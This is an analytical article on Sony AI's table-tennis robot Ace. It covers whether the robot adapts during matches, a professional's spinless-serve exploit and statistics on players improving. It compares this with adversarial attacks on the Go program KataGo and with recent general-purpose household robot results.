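Ace's updates during a rally, as Sony AI describes them, respond to the current shot and don't require it to remember anything about the opponent. Sony AI writes on the project page that Ace is "continually updating its strike trajectory and strategy," which could suggest that it adapts to its opponent, but the same page attributes these updates to the ball's flight and spin.

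In its technical descriptions, Sony doesn't mention such a memory, a record of which shots have worked, or a change to the network's weights during play. Since Ace also picks its type of shot at random, it doesn't seem to learn from its opponent during a match, even if it receives the same serve ten times.

Other robots, including DeepMind's table tennis arm and the curling robot Curly, have adjusted their play to what happened earlier in a match.

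Learning about an opponent during a short match is hard because there is little data. A game lasts about 20 points. At the April 2025 average of five shots per rally, Ace would hit about 50 balls in a game. About ten of these would be serves, which leaves an average of four or five tries for each of the nine skills it used in 2026.

Suppose an opponent normally fails to return 20% of Ace's shots, but fails half the time against one skill. In five tries, an ordinary skill will produce at least two misses about 26% of the time by luck. If Ace has eight ordinary skills, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them will look almost as good as the one that troubles the opponent. A robot that simply counted its successes would often choose the wrong shot, and the game would be over by the time it had tried each skill five times.

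People need less data because they already know a lot about other players. Someone who sees an opponent reach late for a ball to the backhand can guess the reason from a single point. A robot might gain similar knowledge by practising against many simulated opponents with different weaknesses. But those weaknesses would have to resemble those of real people, and they are probably harder to simulate accurately than the flight of a ball.

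### Takenaka's knuckle serve

An opponent who finds a weakness in Ace can keep exploiting it until Sony retrains the robot. Takenaka did this with his knuckle serve, which has almost no spin. Ace answered it with simple returns that he could attack with the third shot of the rally. In comments reported by Dunham, he called this "the key reason why I was able to win".

There is a plausible physical explanation. A receiver can reuse some of the spin on an incoming ball. For example, when a player slices a topspin ball, the ball keeps turning the same way in space, so topspin on the way in becomes backspin on the way out. A knuckle ball has no spin to reuse, so the receiver has to create all of it. The Ace of April 2025 put less spin on the ball than people did, and a spinless serve would have exposed this. Neither Takenaka nor Sony gives this explanation. Knuckle serves may also have been scarce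 in the training data.

A weakness like this can decide a match. Suppose a player wins 45% of all points against Ace. If points are independent and the first to 11 wins, he will win about 32% of games. If the knuckle serve then raises his share to 60% on the points he serves, which are about half the total, he will win 52.5% of all points and about 59% of games.

Against a person, the advantage would probably shrink as the match went on, because a receiver who had lost several points to the knuckle serve would begin to expect it and attack it. Ace had no apparent way to adapt during a match, although Sony could add more knuckle serves to the next round of training. Takenaka has also lost to Ace, and it isn't clear whether he used the same serve in those matches or whether it still works against the 2026 version.

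Dürr conceded to Dunham that professionals are good at "finding weaknesses". Hirano told Sony AI that she usually spots them through an opponent's emotions, which Ace doesn't have. But Takenaka's success suggests another way to find them, because he could see which of his serves came back as easy balls.

### Did the professionals improve as they played?

If people quickly learn how to beat Ace, the professionals should have done better in their later matches. The 2026 scores allow a rough test of this, provided that Sony listed each session's matches in the order of play. If so, Ryuzaki lost his first match and won the next two, while Igarashi won his first and lost his second. Each player's share of points is more informative than the match results, because there were hundreds of points and only 24 matches.

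| Opponent | Share of points in first match | Share in later matches that day |
|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 33% | 41% |
| Shiomi | 31% | 43% |
| Ono | 58% | 66% |
| Okano | 31% | 12% |
| Kihara | 15% | 38% |
| Ryuzaki | 19% | 53% |
| Igarashi | 54% | 41% |
| Hirano | 29% | 31% |

Six of the eight players won a larger share after their first match, and the average change was a gain of about seven percentage points. This would fit with the players learning, but the changes vary so much between players that an average change at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 30% of the time if there were no real trend.

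Ryuzaki's improvement is the most striking. If his chance of winning a point had stayed the same all day, a jump as large as his would happen well under 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because it singles out the most extreme of eight players. He probably did play better after the first match, but the scores don't show why. He may have worked out how to play Ace, or started badly and warmed up. Okano and Igarashi did worse in their second matches, perhaps because they were tired or had been lucky in the first.

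Shiomi is the only one of the eight with a published return visit. On 26 February she won 41% of the points and one of four matches. On 18 March she won 34% of the points and lost both matches. She had three weeks between visits to think about the first one, but Sony's engineers had the same time to improve the robot, and they haven't said what they changed. Her results could mean that she learned nothing about Ace, or that she learned a good deal but faced a stronger robot.

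A better test would keep one version of Ace unchanged and invite the same professionals back several times over a few months. If they won more and more often, Ace's record against newcomers would overstate its strength.

### Who adapts between rounds

Sony's team changed Ace a great deal between April 2025 and April 2026. They recorded the matches, corrected the simulator, added new shots to the practice and trained another network. Maeda told Sony AI's blog that "we always learn something new from a different opponent", with "we" referring to Sony's team.

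Sony AI rightly treats this as an advantage of learning systems, because the team could improve Ace "mostly through retraining rather than redesigning". If engineers had programmed each stroke by hand, they would have had to rewrite many of them for faster opponents. With Ace, they could add faster balls to its training so that it learned new strokes.

However, this kind of adaptation depends on people noticing what went wrong. The robot supplied the data, but Sony's engineers identified the overlong smashes and the serves that won almost no points outright.

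Human players also improve between tournaments with help from coaches, but they can change their play during a match too, which Ace apparently can't. Sony could narrow the gap by automating more of the work of improving Ace. If Ace could retrain overnight on that day's points, it could adapt during a week-long tournament, though an opponent would still have the whole first match to exploit a weakness.

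### How people beat superhuman Go programs

A stronger version of Ace might still have weaknesses like this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacking program.

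People could exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, which stopped the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three kinds of defence: training on such examples, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker still won 81% of games against the defended program at a superhuman setting. Training this attacker took less than 5% as much computing as training the program it beat.

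Ace would be harder to attack than KataGo in some ways. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, but only Sony can query Ace's. A person also can't place a ball as exactly as a Go stone, and Ace varies its shots at random. But KataGo had a weakness that people could learn to exploit, even though it was far stronger than any human and looked many moves ahead. Ace is much closer to its opponents' level and doesn't look ahead in this way.

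Ace's training probably has different gaps from KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness came from playing only against itself, which may have made it less likely to explore unusual positions. Ace practised mainly on balls that people had hit, so its gaps are more likely to be in shots that nobody in the data had tried. Sony could search for them in its simulator by training a second program to find balls that Ace returns badly. That would be easier than waiting for professionals to find them, though the Go results suggest that the search would miss some.

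### Uses outside sport

Table tennis is one narrow task, and Sony's largest claims are about other tasks. Dürr told Dunham that similar techniques could help in manufacturing, service robots, entertainment and "safety-critical physical domains". Sony AI's blog also lists assistive robots and rehabilitation. In Sony AI's announcement, Stone said expert performance under such conditions "opens the door to an entirely new class of real-world applications". He was more modest on the blog, where he compared Ace to the Apollo programme and said its value lay in the technologies that would come out of it rather than in immediate products.

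The roboticist Esther Colombini views sport as a proxy for the wider abilities that researchers want robots to have. Its advantages are that it provides a score, fixed rules and skilled opponents who are trying to win. But a proxy is useful only if success in it tends to go with success in the real task. Chess once seemed a good proxy for general intelligence, until computers mastered it with methods of little use elsewhere.

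Table tennis is a reasonable test of how quickly a robot reacts to a moving object, but a poor test of reliability, because Ace could miss up to a quarter of the balls and still beat elite players. A factory robot that failed to avoid a worker's hand even 1% of the time would be dangerous. Ace's record therefore gives little support to the suggestion in Sony's announcement that the work prepares the way for robots that operate "safely and reliably" around people.

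Walia makes a narrower argument about safety. Most industrial robots work behind barriers because they can't react quickly enough to unexpected human behaviour, and Ace shows that a robot can react faster than a person. Fast reactions would help, but a robot near people must also recognise a hand or a face and predict where it will go, whereas a table separated Ace from its opponent. Ace's speed is also a hazard, which is why early opponents wore helmets and pads.

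O'Brien adds that it is "not hard to imagine" such fast, perceptive hardware in war, though he doesn't report any military plans at Sony. Tracking a fast object and moving to meet it resembles intercepting a missile or a drone, but warships have carried guns that automatically track and fire at incoming missiles since the 1980s. Ace would more likely contribute to training methods or cheap optical sensors than to the basic idea.

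### What could carry over

The privileged critic is probably the easiest part to reuse, because it is a training method that doesn't depend on a particular sport or robot. It requires only a simulator that provides the exact state of the task. Sony used a version of it for its racing program before applying it to Ace, and researchers have used similar critics to train humanoid robots to play table tennis.

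The sensors could follow other small, fast objects, such as parts falling from a machine. But the method for measuring spin needs a visible mark on an object of known shape. The nine cameras also work only in a space where someone has installed and calibrated them. Fixed cameras would suit a factory cell, but a robot that moves around a hospital would need to carry its sensors.

Ace's safety check could carry over as well. Circuit Digest describes the learned policy as working inside a controller that uses optimisation to prevent collisions. In a common version of this method, the policy suggests a set of joint speeds, u_π, and the controller looks for the closest set, u, that keeps the arm safe:

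minimise ‖u − u_π‖², subject to ∇d(q) · u ≥ −α d(q)

Here q is the arm's posture and d(q) is its distance from the table. ∇d(q) · u is the rate at which that distance changes, and α is a constant that sets how fast the arm may approach. If α is 20 per second, an arm 10 centimetres above the table may move toward it at up to 2 metres per second, and an arm 1 centimetre above it at up to only 0.2. The arm can still move quickly along the table. If the policy's output is already safe, the controller doesn't change it.

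This kind of check needs only the robot's shape and the obstacle's position, so engineers could add it to a policy for welding or packing. Sony's constraints may differ from the textbook ones, but Ace's main obstacle is a table that never moves. To protect a person, the controller would also need to know where that person was and how fast they might move.

Most of the rest is specific to table tennis. The simulator models one kind of ball, table and racket rubber. The recorded shots, the nine skills and the library of serves have no obvious use in other work. The policy takes measurements of a ball and moves the joints of one unusual arm, so it couldn't pick up a cup. Even a heavier ball would probably require new models and more training. The arm's designers could reuse their method for making parts light and stiff, but would have to apply it to different loads.

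Sony doesn't appear to have announced any use of Ace's technology outside table tennis by December 2026, and Sony AI's project page lists none. The claims are therefore still predictions, but less than eight months had passed since the announcement, so the lack of an announced use doesn't show that they are wrong.

### General-purpose robots in new homes

Other companies have tested adaptability across tasks more directly, with robots that move far more slowly than Ace. In April 2025, the month Ace first beat elite players, the American company Physical Intelligence argued in *π0.5* (2025) that generalization was a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity, and the biggest it faced. By generalization it meant doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Its example was a cleaning robot, which would find different objects in different places in every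 home.

A year later, six days before Sony announced Ace, Physical Intelligence presented a newer model in *π0.7* (2026). The model could do some tasks missing from its training data by combining skills from other tasks. It operated unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and it folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data. The company called these results the "first signs" of this ability.

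The model is also much larger than Ace's. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines a language model with four billion parameters and a network with 860 million that produces the movements. Ace's 2026 policy has about 4.5 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many. A household robot has to interpret spoken or written requests and pictures of cluttered rooms. Ace receives a short list of measurements and has only milliseconds to respond, so a small network suits it better.

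N + 1's *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки* (2026) reports that another model, from the robotics company Generalist, learned an action from a single demonstration and then used a banana instead of a brush. Ace's matches did not require this kind of adaptation, since it always had the same racket and the same goal.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a larger test in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not trained on Figure's large collection of human behaviour. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials and adds that Figure had not collected data in those homes beforehand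 or tuned the model for any of them.

That is a large improvement, but a household robot that fails at 44% of its tasks would still need a person to watch it. Apple reported a higher success rate in November. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes and that it then succeeded 91% of the time in real interiors it had not seen. The two companies used different robots and tests, so we can't tell from these rates which system is better. But Apple's result shows that training in simulation, which worked for Ace on one court, can also prepare a robot for many different rooms.

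*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that in earlier benchmarks, these robots were usually more sensitive to a new camera angle, or to new starting positions of the robot and the objects, than to different lighting or backgrounds. Ace had to return a different shot each time, but its cameras and the table stayed in place.

As of October 2026, no robot could reliably do the whole of a household's laundry, according to Robohub, and even folding was still difficult. Laundry requires far less speed than table tennis, and no opponent is trying to make the robot fail. But clothes come in many shapes and crumple differently each time, and homes have different machines and cupboards.
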